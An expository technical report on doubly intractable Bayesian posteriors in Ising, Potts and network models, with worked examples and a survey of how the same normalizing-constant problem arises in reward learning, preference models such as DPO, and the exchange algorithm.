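# Doubly intractable posteriors in spatial statistics and network modeling, and what they imply for inferring human objectives

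## Why a parameter-dependent normalizing constant blocks ordinary Bayesian inference

In Bayesian statistics, a doubly intractable posterior is a probability distribution over a model's unknown parameters that contains two sums or integrals that are infeasible to compute. One is the normalizing function Z(θ), which runs over every possible data set and changes with the parameter θ. The other is the evidence p(y), which runs over every possible value of θ. Standard simulation methods avoid computing the evidence but still need Z(θ).

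Statisticians encountered this difficulty in models of social networks and of spatial patterns such as magnets, images and disease maps, and over the past two decades they have developed a family of algorithms for it. Researchers who try to infer a person's goals from their actions often start from the same formula and can run into the same difficulty. Some have begun to use these algorithms.

### Bayes' rule and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

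Write y for the observed data and θ for the unknown parameters. The likelihood p(y | θ) is the probability of the data under the model when the parameters equal θ, and the prior p(θ) expresses what the analyst believed about θ beforehand. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the belief about θ after seeing y:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y), where p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ.

The evidence p(y) is a sum of two terms if θ has only two candidate values, but if θ consists of a dozen continuous parameters, it is a twelve-dimensional integral that usually has no closed form.

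Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral. It produces a long random sequence of parameter values, each depending only on the one before, such that the share of the sequence lying in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. The analyst then reads averages and intervals off the sequence. The standard recipe is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeats three steps from a current value θ:

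1. Draw a proposal θ′ from some distribution q(θ′ | θ), for instance a normal distribution centred on θ.
2. Compute the acceptance ratio a = [p(θ′ | y) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(θ | y) q(θ′ | θ)].
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Move to θ′ if the number is below a; otherwise stay at θ and count θ again.

Suppose proposals are symmetric and θ′ has three times the posterior probability of θ. The chain accepts every proposed move from θ to θ′ and one in three of the proposed moves back. If it spends three times as long at θ′ as at θ, it moves equally often in each direction, so these proportions, which match the posterior, hold steady. Step 2 uses only the ratio of posterior probabilities, and p(y) divides both of them, so it cancels.

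### Three models and one formula

All of this assumes that the likelihood itself is easy to evaluate. For three widely used families of models it isn't, and Moores, Pettitt and Mengersen (2020), in *Bayesian Computation with Intractable Likelihoods*, write all three in a single form:

p(y | θ) = exp(θ·s(y)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·s(y′)), summing over every possible data set y′.

Here s(y) is a short list of summaries of the data, called sufficient statistics because the likelihood depends on the data only through them. The numerator is the weight of outcome y, and dividing by the total weight Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. These models are also energy-based models, in which outcome y has energy −θ·s(y) and weight exp(−energy).

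The Ising model came from physics, as a description of atomic spins in a magnet. Each of n sites on a lattice has a value y_i of −1 or +1, and

p(y | θ) = exp(θ Σ y_i y_j) / Z(θ),

where the sum takes each pair of neighbouring sites once. A pair that matches contributes +1 and a pair that differs contributes −1, so a positive θ favours patches of equal values. In image analysis the two values can stand for foreground and background. A further parameter, multiplying Σ y_i, shifts the balance between the two values.

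The Potts model allows q values per site instead of two, and its statistic is the number of neighbouring pairs that match:

p(y | θ) = exp(θ · number of matching pairs) / Z(θ).

*A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (Stoehr, 2017) lists image segmentation, disease mapping and genetic analysis among the uses of such models. Often the lattice is hidden, so the analyst sees a noisy pixel at each site and wants to infer the label behind it. The Potts model then serves as a prior under which neighbouring labels tend to agree.

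In an exponential random graph model (ERGM) the data are a network. For every pair among n people, y records whether a tie exists, and the statistics count features of the whole network:

p(y | θ) = exp(θ₁ · edges + θ₂ · triangles + …) / Z(θ).

A positive triangle parameter means that friends of friends are friends more often than the overall number of ties would produce. Sociologists, epidemiologists, political scientists and organisational researchers use ERGMs to test such hypotheses, according to *Bayesian perspectives on exponential random graph models* (Caimo and Gollini, 2026).

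Z(θ) is hard to compute because its sum has a term for every possible configuration. An Ising model with n sites has 2^n configurations, and an undirected network on n people has 2^(n(n−1)/2). For 100 black-and-white pixels, Moores and colleagues estimate that a supercomputer performing 10^17 operations a second would need more than 400,000 years to compute the sum. An Ising model with 300 sites has more than 2 × 10^90 configurations, and so does a network of only 25 people, since 25 people form 300 pairs.

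The number of states can overstate the difficulty, though. An ERGM whose only statistic is the number of edges also has 2^(n(n−1)/2) networks, but its ties are independent, so the sum factorises into (1 + e^θ)^(n(n−1)/2), which is easy to compute. The sum can sometimes be computed even with dependence. In *An efficient Markov chain Monte Carlo method*, Møller, Pettitt and colleagues (2006) calculated the exact normalizing constant for a 10 by 30 Ising lattice, which has those same 2 × 10^90 configurations, using a recursion that relies on each site interacting only with its neighbours. But the computation such recursions require grows exponentially with the size of the lattice, as Stoehr points out, and Møller and colleagues had no exact answer to compare with for the 50 by 50 and 100 by 100 lattices in the same paper. Z(θ) is intractable when there are many outcomes and the dependence between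 variables leaves no shortcut for computing the sum.

### Where the constant cancels and where it stays

Simulating data from these models is fairly routine. *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026) compares this with the harder problem of inferring the models' parameters to show where the two differ.

In the easy problem θ is fixed and the analyst wants random data sets from p(y | θ). Metropolis–Hastings applies, with data sets in the role that parameters played above. The current state is a lattice y, the proposal y* is the same lattice with one site flipped, and with symmetric proposals the acceptance ratio is

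[exp(θ·s(y*)) / Z(θ)] / [exp(θ·s(y)) / Z(θ)] = exp(θ·[s(y*) − s(y)]).

The unknown constant Z(θ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. When a single site flips, only its neighbours affect the difference in s. The chain may still move slowly from one kind of configuration to another, which is a serious practical problem.

In the hard problem the data are fixed and θ varies. Substituting the likelihood into the acceptance ratio, again with symmetric proposals, gives

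a = [p(θ′) / p(θ)] × exp((θ′ − θ)·s(y)) × Z(θ) / Z(θ′).

The evidence p(y) cancels in the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance ratio, but the likelihood's normalizing constants do not, because one is evaluated at the current θ and the other at the proposed θ′. Running the chain would require computing their ratio at every step, each time for a new θ′.

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, considered choosing a proposal that cancels the ratio of Z terms. In principle, a proposal q(θ′ | θ) proportional to 1/Z(θ′) would do this, but building it requires knowing Z, and it would propose values without regard to the data. They called the problem doubly intractable because MCMC is exact only after infinitely many iterations, and here even one iteration is infeasible. Caimo and Gollini instead attribute the two difficulties to the two unknown quantities,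 Z(θ) and p(y). This report uses their definition.

Why not simply leave Z(θ) out? The slope of the log-likelihood gives the reason. For these models it equals

s(y) − E_θ[s(Y)],

the observed statistics minus their average over data sets drawn from the model at θ. The second term comes entirely from Z(θ). With it, the likelihood rewards a parameter value for reproducing what was observed. Without it, any positive statistic pushes θ upward forever, because a larger θ gives the data more weight and nothing records that it gives more weight to many other data sets as well.

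### Four sites in a ring

A lattice small enough to solve by hand shows the size of the error. Take four Ising sites in a ring, so that there are four neighbouring pairs, and let s(y) = Σ y_i y_j over those pairs. There are 2^4 = 16 configurations. In two of them all sites match and s = 4. In two the signs alternate around the ring and s = −4. In the other twelve, two pairs match and two differ, so s = 0. Adding up the weights,

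Z(θ) = 2e^(4θ) + 12 + 2e^(−4θ).

Two hypotheses have equal prior probability. Under θ = 0, the sites are independent coin flips, and under θ = 0.5, neighbours tend to agree. The normalizing constants are Z(0) = 16 and Z(0.5) ≈ 27.05. If all four sites match, the likelihood is 1/16 = 0.0625 under θ = 0 and e²/27.05 = 0.273 under θ = 0.5, so the posterior probability of θ = 0.5 is 0.273 / (0.273 + 0.0625) = 0.814. An analyst who drops Z compares e² with 1 and gets 0.881.

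| Observed ring | s(y) | Configurations | Exact posterior for θ = 0.5 | Z left out | Z left out, counting matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites match | 4 | 2 | 0.814 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Two pairs match, two differ | 0 | 12 | 0.372 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Signs alternate | −4 | 2 | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.500 |

In the middle row, s(y) = 0, which is evidence against θ = 0.5 because s averages about 2.15 under that value, well above 0. The numerator exp(θ·0) equals 1 for every θ, so all of this evidence comes from the normalizing function Z. Omitting Z leaves the posterior at the prior, 0.5.

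The last column shows the result of writing the same model with a different statistic. Stoehr notes that a two-value Potts model, which counts matching pairs, is the Ising model with a parameter twice as large, so θ = 0.5 in the ring becomes 1 and every probability in the model stays the same. The exact posterior is unchanged, but the posterior without Z changes a great deal, and for the mixed ring it now favours the wrong hypothesis by more than seven to one. Ignoring Z therefore makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write the statistic.

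More data would not help either. In the original coding, leaving out Z multiplies the odds in favour of θ = 0.5 by 27.05/16 ≈ 1.69 for any single ring, and by about 190 for ten independent rings. The bias is also predictable before any data arrive. Averaged over the rings that the two hypotheses predict, the correct posterior probability of θ = 0.5 must equal its prior probability of 0.5, but without Z the average is 0.602.

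The Metropolis–Hastings chain reproduces these numbers. Suppose all sites match and the chain always proposes switching between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. From θ = 0 the acceptance ratio is e² × 16/27.05 = 4.37, so the chain always moves. From θ = 0.5 the ratio is the reciprocal, so the chain moves back with probability 0.229. In the long run it spends 1/(1 + 0.229) = 0.814 of its steps at θ = 0.5. Without the factor 16/27.05, the chain still appears to run normally, but that fraction converges to 0.881.

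### From rigid spheres to doubly intractable posteriors

The easy problem was solved long before the hard one. In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) wanted to compute the average properties of a substance whose particle configurations have probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy, T the temperature and k a physical constant. They moved one particle at a time, accepting every move that lowered the energy and accepting a move that raised it by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), so they never needed the total weight of all configurations. They applied the method to 224 rigid spheres in two dimensions, not to an Ising system as Haran and colleagues report, and each point on the pressure curve took the Los Alamos computer four to five hours. Hastings extended the rule to asymmetric proposals in 1970, as Lopes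 (2026) records in *Top 10 most cited MCMC papers, chronologically*.

Spatial statistics introduced models whose parameters someone might want to infer. Julian Besag's 1974 paper, excerpted by Green (2011) in *Julian Besag FRS, 1945–2010*, was motivated by plant ecology, including the spread of a viral disease by insects across a rectangular array of tomato plants. Besag specified each site's probability given its neighbours and used a theorem of Hammersley and Clifford to find which joint distributions are consistent with such local rules. The local probabilities are easy to compute, but the joint distribution they imply has an intractable Z(θ), and a year later Besag proposed pseudolikelihood, a method that estimates θ from the local probabilities alone.

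Geyer and Thompson (1992), in *Constrained Monte Carlo maximum likelihood for dependent data*, approximated the likelihood itself, using data simulated at one parameter value to estimate how Z changes at others. In the ring, the average of e^(0.5·s(y)) over configurations drawn at θ = 0 is Z(0.5)/Z(0) = 1.69. The estimate degrades when the two parameter values generate very different data. Geyer and Thompson sought a single best value of θ. Bayesian statisticians had meanwhile taken up MCMC with enthusiasm. Besag, Green and colleagues (1995), in *Bayesian Computation and Stochastic Systems*, counted some 40 years of its use in statistical physics, 20 in spatial statistics and five in general Bayesian inference. Møller and colleagues wrote that the usual practice for models with an unknown Z(θ) was to put an estimate of the ratio of Z values into the acceptance step, "hoping that the algorithm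 then has an equilibrium distribution close" to the posterior.

Murray and Ghahramani conjectured in 2004 that for general models of this type no tractable MCMC scheme would have exactly the right long-run distribution. The method of Møller and colleagues, in circulation by the same year and published in 2006, avoids the problem for models that permit exact simulation by extending the chain with an auxiliary data set, chosen so that the Z terms cancel. Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay simplified this method into the exchange algorithm in 2006. They held that the conjecture still stood, because exact simulation is infeasible for many models.

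### People in place of lattices

Inferring a person's objective from behaviour requires a likelihood for that behaviour, usually the Boltzmann-rational model. In this model, a person with reward parameters θ chooses behaviour ξ with probability P(ξ | θ) = exp(β·R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ), where R is the total reward of ξ and Z(θ) is the sum or integral of exp(β·R(ξ′, θ)) over all the behaviours ξ′ open to the person. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the modeled person favours higher reward. At β = 0 every behaviour is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best one. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for someone whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of optimal. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023)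 applies the model to a person guiding a robot arm along a path ξ. The reward is often linear, R(ξ, θ) = θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) adds up features such as height above the table over the whole path. The likelihood is then exp(βθ·Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), which is the lattice formula with feature totals as the sufficient statistics and βθ as the parameter. Bayes' rule puts Z(θ) in the posterior over rewards as it did for the ring, which is why Hoegerman and Losey call reward learning in continuous spaces doubly intractable. Whether Z(θ) can be computed in a given case depends on how many behaviours the person could have chosen from.

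## Which reward and preference models are doubly intractable

A reward model leads to a doubly intractable posterior when its normalizer both changes with the unknown reward and is infeasible to compute. A normalizer that has the same value for every candidate reward cancels in the Metropolis–Hastings ratio, however hard it is to compute, and a normalizer with only two terms is easy to compute even though it changes with the reward. The evidence is usually intractable in these models anyway, so whether the posterior is doubly intractable tends to depend on which variable the model normalizes over.

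### Demonstrations of a whole trajectory

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Its maximum-entropy version usually looks for a single best value of the reward parameters θ, while its Bayesian version looks for a posterior over them. Both can use the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, exp(β·R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ), where ξ is a trajectory, the sequence of states that the person or robot passes through. A posterior based on this likelihood is the standard doubly intractable case, because Z(θ) is an integral over trajectories that has to be recomputed for each θ. For a robot arm with seven joints and 20 time points, that integral has 140 dimensions.

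Hoegerman and Losey give an example small enough to solve. A person shows a robot the angle s at which to hold a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). If the person wants the cup horizontal (θ = 0), the reward is −5(s + 1). If the person wants it vertical (θ = π/2), the reward is −(π/2 − s). With β = 1, the normalizers are Z(0) ≈ 0.00135 and Z(π/2) ≈ 0.792. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, the exact posterior probability of "horizontal" is 0.95. Without Z it is 0.03, because the "horizontal" reward is lower at every angle. Z matters here, but it is a one-dimensional integral, so the posterior is not doubly intractable.

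Z(θ) can be tractable even when the number of possible trajectories is very large. On a 10 by 10 grid with four moves per step, there are 4^20, or about 10^12, possible 20-step paths. But the reward adds up step by step, and the next cell depends only on the current cell and the move. The total weight of all continuations from a cell is therefore a sum over the four moves, where each term is exp(β·reward of the next cell) times the total weight of continuations from that next cell. Working backward from the last step takes about 8,000 terms in all. Møller and colleagues used the same kind of structure in their 10 by 30 lattice. In a continuous space, each backward step is an integral over states. This integral has a closed form in special cases, such as linear dynamics with a quadratic reward, but otherwise becomes infeasible to compute as the number of dimensions grows.

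Hoegerman and Losey prove that Z(θ) can be left out if it is constant, and then look for linear rewards that make it constant. For vectors θ of length one, they conclude that Z is constant if and only if the feature totals of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. That condition is not quite right, because Z also depends on how many trajectories share each feature total. In the ring of four sites, Z(0.5) = Z(−0.5) because s = 4 and s = −4 are equally common, even though most configurations have s = 0 and so are at a different distance from zero. It is enough that the feature totals have the same distribution in every direction. Real tasks rarely meet even this weaker condition, since features such as height above a table and distance travelled are never negative.

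Leaving Z out also has a predictable effect. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, consider only rewards for reaching some goal g, which gives the posterior

P(g | ξ) ∝ p(g) · exp(total reward of ξ under g) / Z_g.

If most trajectories would collect a high reward under a goal, Z_g is large, and a high-reward demonstration is only weak evidence for that goal. Omitting Z_g biases the inference toward goals that are easy to reach. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, which matches the states a demonstrator visits and ignores Z_g, systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy. Their own method trains a network to approximate the posterior without computing Z_g.

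Some methods model each action separately, with probability proportional to exp(β·Q(state, action; θ)), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. The posterior is not doubly intractable, because the normalizer has only one term per available action. Finding the Q values still requires solving a planning problem for each proposed θ, which may be slow.

### Independent demonstrations and dependent corrections

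People usually give more than one demonstration. If they choose each of K trajectories without regard to the others, the likelihoods multiply:

P(ξ₁, …, ξ_K | θ) = exp(β·Σ R(ξ_i, θ)) / Z(θ)^K.

There is still only one unknown function, Z(θ), but any error in estimating it compounds across demonstrations. If the estimate of Z(θ)/Z(θ′) is 5% too high, the acceptance ratio is off by a factor of about 2.7 after 20 demonstrations.

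Corrections are different, because a person who nudges a moving robot arm is usually repairing the result of the previous nudge. For this case Hoegerman and Losey give a score to the whole data set D, for example

**R**(D, θ) = Σ [R(ξ_i, θ) − ‖ξ_i − ξ_{i−1}‖²],

in which the squared distance penalizes large jumps between successive trajectories. The normalizer becomes a single integral of exp(β·**R**(D′, θ)) over every possible set of K trajectories. With ten corrections to the 140-dimensional arm movement, it has 1,400 dimensions. An exponential random graph model has the same structure: its triangle term links the ties, so one normalizer covers the whole network. Without the distance penalty the integral splits into separate factors of Z(θ), just as a network model with only an edge count splits into separate ties.

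The joint normalizer is a modeling choice. In a step-by-step model, the person instead picks each correction ξ_i given the previous one, and each correction has its own normalizer Z(θ, ξ_{i−1}), an integral over single trajectories. Only the joint model gives extra weight to early corrections from which good later ones are within easy reach, as if the person planned ahead. Both models are doubly intractable in continuous spaces, though the step-by-step integrals are over a much smaller space.

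### Reward functions as evidence

A person can also reveal an objective by writing down a reward function, and the written version may be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written "proxy" as evidence about the true reward. An engineer chooses proxy weights w̃ and tries them in a training environment. A robot that plans with w̃ in that environment produces average feature totals φ̃(w̃). If the true weights are w, the likelihood is

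P(w̃ | w) = exp(β·w·φ̃(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(β·w·φ̃(v)) dv over every proxy v the engineer could have written.

The engineer makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among reward functions. The engineer is likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces in training scores well under the true reward.

In the paper's main example, the training environment contains grass and dirt but no lava. The lava total is therefore zero for every proxy, so the true weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and Z(w), and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was under the prior. If the robot also plans cautiously, it avoids lava in a new environment even though the written reward does not penalize it.

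The normalizer Z(w) changes with w, and for continuous weights it is an integral over infinitely many proxies. Evaluating the integrand at a single v also requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the result doubly intractable, citing Murray and colleagues. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the term for the planning problem inside the integral, which is not its usual meaning. The posterior would be doubly intractable even if planning took no computation, because Z(w) and the evidence would both still be intractable. Planning is a third difficulty, and the easiest of the three to manage, because the totals φ̃(v) do not depend on w. If the engineer had only 1,000 possible proxies, solving 1,000 planning problems once would give Z(w) exactly for every w.

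Ratner and colleagues ask the engineer for a separate proxy reward in each of N environments. The proxies are independent given the true reward, but the same proxy produces different behaviour in different environments, so the posterior contains a product of N different normalizers. K repeated demonstrations instead share one normalizer, which enters the posterior as Z(θ)^K.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also try a substitute normalizer, (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β, which integrates over trajectories and so avoids planning for every alternative proxy. This treats the engineer as if they had given β independent demonstrations with feature totals φ̃(w̃), which turns the model into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with that model's intractable constant. With either normalizer, adding a fixed amount to a feature on every trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged, which would not be true if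 the constant were dropped.

### Comparisons and rankings

Suppose that, instead of demonstrating, the person looks at two options and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With rewards of 2 and 1 the probability is 0.73. The normalizer changes with the reward, exactly as Z(θ) does, but it has two terms. The options may themselves be long robot trajectories in a continuous space without changing this, since the sum covers only what the person was asked to choose between. The posterior over reward parameters still needs MCMC because of the evidence, and ordinary Metropolis–Hastings is sufficient.

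The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = Π_k exp(r(y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(r(y_j)).

For ten items, the model's ten denominators contain 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 terms in total, so computing them doesn't require a sum over all 3,628,800 possible rankings.

### How the constant cancels in direct preference optimization

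Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a standard objective: find a distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x that earns a high average reward r(x, y) while staying close to a reference model π_ref. A coefficient β multiplies the penalty for moving away, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The optimal distribution is

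π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y′ | x) · exp(r(x, y′)/β) over every possible response.

This β divides the reward, so it acts as the inverse of the rationality parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are already about 10^47 responses of ten tokens. Z(x) also changes with the reward r, although the notation hides it. It has both of the properties that make a posterior doubly intractable, and yet DPO never has to compute it:

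1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).
2. Write this for the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, and subtract. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel.
3. Substitute the difference into the Bradley–Terry model: P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(β log[π_r(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_r(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

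DPO then replaces π_r with the language model being trained and adjusts that model to make the observed preferences probable. This introduces no new normalizing constant, because a language model normalizes each token's probability over the vocabulary, so its response probabilities already sum to one. The implied reward β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] is the version of r for which Z(x) = 1. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every reward has such a version, which differs from the original only by an amount that depends on the prompt and so does not affect comparisons between responses to that prompt. The cancellation extends to Plackett–Luce rankings of responses to one prompt.

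If a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards 1, 0 and −1, and β = 1, then Z(x) = 1.733 and the optimal probabilities are 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The log ratios of optimal to reference probability are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. The differences between them equal the differences in reward, but each log ratio is lower than its reward by log Z(x) = 0.55. If all three responses to a second prompt have reward 1, the optimal probabilities equal the reference probabilities and every log ratio is 0. A response with reward 1 therefore has a log ratio of 0.45 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, so comparing reward levels across prompts requires log Z(x).

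The constant also reappears when the training data are scores for single responses. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) fit the log ratio to r(x, y) − β log Z(x), with no second response to subtract and so cancel the constant. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, which sampling could in principle estimate. But if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, the average depends almost entirely on responses about ten standard deviations above the mean. They put the number of samples needed at roughly 10^40. The variance formula gives an even larger figure, e^100 or about 3 × 10^43, for an error as large as Z(x). They instead replace each reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses that score no higher. Quantiles of a continuous reward are uniform between 0 and 1, so Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)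 for every prompt. This changes the objective, because only a response's rank now counts.

Generating text from π_r raises the same difficulty. Sampling one token at a time requires the average of exp(r/β) over all possible completions after each candidate token. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to match π_r by drawing K responses from the starting model and normalizing over those K alone. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a small network to predict Z(x) from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged and aims for a similar reward-tilted distribution when it generates responses. All these methods take the reward as given, so Z(x) is a fixed unknown number for each prompt, as in simulating an Ising model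 at a known θ, and there is no posterior over rewards to be doubly intractable.

### Energy-based models of language-model outputs

Several recent papers call their reward or preference models energy-based, but an energy-based model's normalizer can be easy or hard to compute. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that one energy function E(x, y) defines different distributions depending on the normalizer. Summing over both x and y gives a joint distribution, while summing over y alone gives a conditional distribution with a separate constant for each x.

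Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, normalize over a single number. Their starting point is an existing reward model that turns a prompt and response into an internal vector e and then into a score r. They add a small network f that gives a whole distribution of scores:

p(r | e) = exp(f(e, r)) / Z(e), where Z(e) = ∫ exp(f(e, r)) dr.

A grid of a thousand values of r would usually approximate this integral well. The integral has to be recomputed for every training example at each setting of the network, so 100,000 examples would take 10^8 evaluations of f per setting, which is a lot of computation but feasible. When Lochab and Zhang maximized the likelihood with an approximate Z(e), training was unstable or gave poor results, so they switched to noise-contrastive estimation, which trains f to tell real scores from artificial ones.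 This problem comes from one way of fitting the model and does not make the posterior doubly intractable. Their data are the scores of the existing reward model, so the distribution describes uncertainty about those scores and involves no new choices by people.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, normalize over every possible response. Their model gives the probability that a person would prefer y to all other responses at once:

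p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)), summing over all token sequences y′.

The reward in this model is β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], as in DPO, but here that form does not remove the normalizing constant. In DPO the weights π_ref · exp(r/β) reduce to π, which sums to one. In this model the weights are (π/π_ref)^β, which need not sum to one. At the start of training, when π = π_ref, every response has weight 1, so the sum is infinite unless response length is limited. With a limit, the sum is finite but has far too many terms to compute, and it changes with the reward, so a prior on the reward would lead to a doubly intractable posterior.

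Hong and colleagues accept the larger sum because it constrains rewards that comparisons leave undetermined. If some response never appears in the data, their model still has a unique best-fitting reward, but Bradley–Terry does not. In practice, they replace the full sum with a short one over the preferred response, the rejected response and some responses written for other prompts. They prove that the error goes to zero as the number of alternatives grows, provided the alternatives are suitably drawn. If the sum includes no responses from other prompts, their loss is the DPO loss.

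Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a language model. They want to recover the reward behind an aligned model π_E by comparing it with the model π₀ from before alignment, and they assume

π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R_θ(x, y)/β) / Z_θ(x).

The unknown θ appears in Z_θ(x), a sum over all responses, so this is the robot-arm problem with text in place of movements. Beigi and colleagues avoid the sum by mixing one response from π_E with K responses from π₀ and asking which one came from π_E. The probability that it is candidate i is proportional to π_E(y_i | x) times the π₀ probabilities of the others, which equals exp(R_θ(x, y_i)/β) / Z_θ(x) times the π₀ probabilities of all K + 1 candidates. Z_θ(x) and the π₀ probabilities are the same for every i, so they cancel when the probabilities are normalized, leaving a sum of K + 1 terms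 in the denominator. If the assumed form of π_E is right, this likelihood is exact for the new question, whereas truncating Z_θ(x) would only approximate the original likelihood.

The table lists what each model normalizes over and whether a Bayesian analysis of its unknown parameters would be doubly intractable.

| Model | Normalizer runs over | Changes with the unknowns? | Doubly intractable? |
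|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in a continuous space | All trajectories | Yes | Yes, apart from special cases |
| Demonstrations on a small grid | All paths, by recursion | Yes | No |
| Single actions from a short list | Available actions | Yes | No, but each term needs planning |
| K independent demonstrations | All trajectories, giving Z(θ)^K | Yes | Same as for one demonstration |
| Dependent corrections | All sets of K trajectories | Yes | Yes |
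| Inverse reward design | All proxies the designer could have written | Yes | Yes, unless the proxies are few |
| Bradley–Terry | Two options | Yes | No |
| Plackett–Luce | Items not yet ranked | Yes | No |
| Direct preference optimization | All responses, but Z(x) cancels | Yes, before cancelling | No |
| Optimal policy for a known reward | All responses | No, the reward is fixed | No, but Z(x) is hard to compute |
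| Distribution over one score (Lochab and Zhang) | One real number | Yes | No |
| Preference over all responses (Hong and colleagues) | All responses | Yes | Yes; no for the short sum used in training |
| Reward behind an aligned model (Beigi and colleagues) | All responses | Yes | Yes; no for the K + 1 candidates |

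## The exchange algorithm and its requirement of exact simulation

Two algorithms from 2006 remove the factor Z(θ)/Z(θ′) from the Metropolis–Hastings ratio by simulating an extra data set at every proposed parameter value. The long-run distribution of both is exactly the posterior if the extra data set is an exact draw from the model. For many models, nobody knows how to produce such a draw in a reasonable amount of computing time.

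Below, f(y; θ) is the unnormalized probability of a data set y, so p(y | θ) = f(y; θ)/Z(θ). In the lattice and network models, f(y; θ) = exp(θ·s(y)).

### The single auxiliary variable method

Møller and colleagues let the chain carry a second data set x alongside θ. If y is a 10 by 30 lattice, so is x. They give x a distribution of their own choosing, usually the model at a fixed estimate θ̂ that the analyst computes from the real data beforehand, for instance by pseudolikelihood. Each step proposes a new θ′ and draws a new x′ from the model at θ′. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio for the pair is

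a = [p(θ′) f(y; θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(θ) f(y; θ) q(θ′ | θ)] × [f(x′; θ̂) f(x; θ)] / [f(x; θ̂) f(x′; θ′)].

Every term left in the acceptance ratio is computable because the normalizing constants cancel. The likelihood of y contributes Z(θ)/Z(θ′), the proposal probabilities of x′ and x contribute the reciprocal, and Z(θ̂) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The method is ordinary Metropolis–Hastings on the joint space of θ and x, so discarding x leaves draws of θ from the posterior.

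However, the chain can get stuck on a particular x. Take the ring of four sites with θ̂ = 0.5, with the chain at θ = 0 and an auxiliary ring whose sites all match. If the chain proposes a mixed auxiliary ring and the same θ, the ratio is 1/e² ≈ 0.135, so it will probably reject the proposal even though θ wouldn't change. A poor θ̂ makes this worse, and Murray and colleagues found that the method needs better estimates as the data set grows.

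### The exchange algorithm step by step

The exchange algorithm needs neither θ̂ nor a stored x. From a current value θ it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a proposal θ′ from q(θ′ | θ).
2. Draw an auxiliary data set w from the model at θ′, with probability f(w; θ′)/Z(θ′).
3. Compute a = [p(θ′) f(y; θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [p(θ) f(y; θ) q(θ′ | θ)] × f(w; θ)/f(w; θ′).
4. Move to θ′ with probability min(1, a); otherwise stay at θ. Discard w either way.

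The name comes from the weights in step 3. The numerator pairs the real data with θ′ and the simulated data with θ, and the denominator has them the other way round. With symmetric proposals, the lattice and network models give

a = [p(θ′)/p(θ)] × exp((θ′ − θ)·[s(y) − s(w)]).

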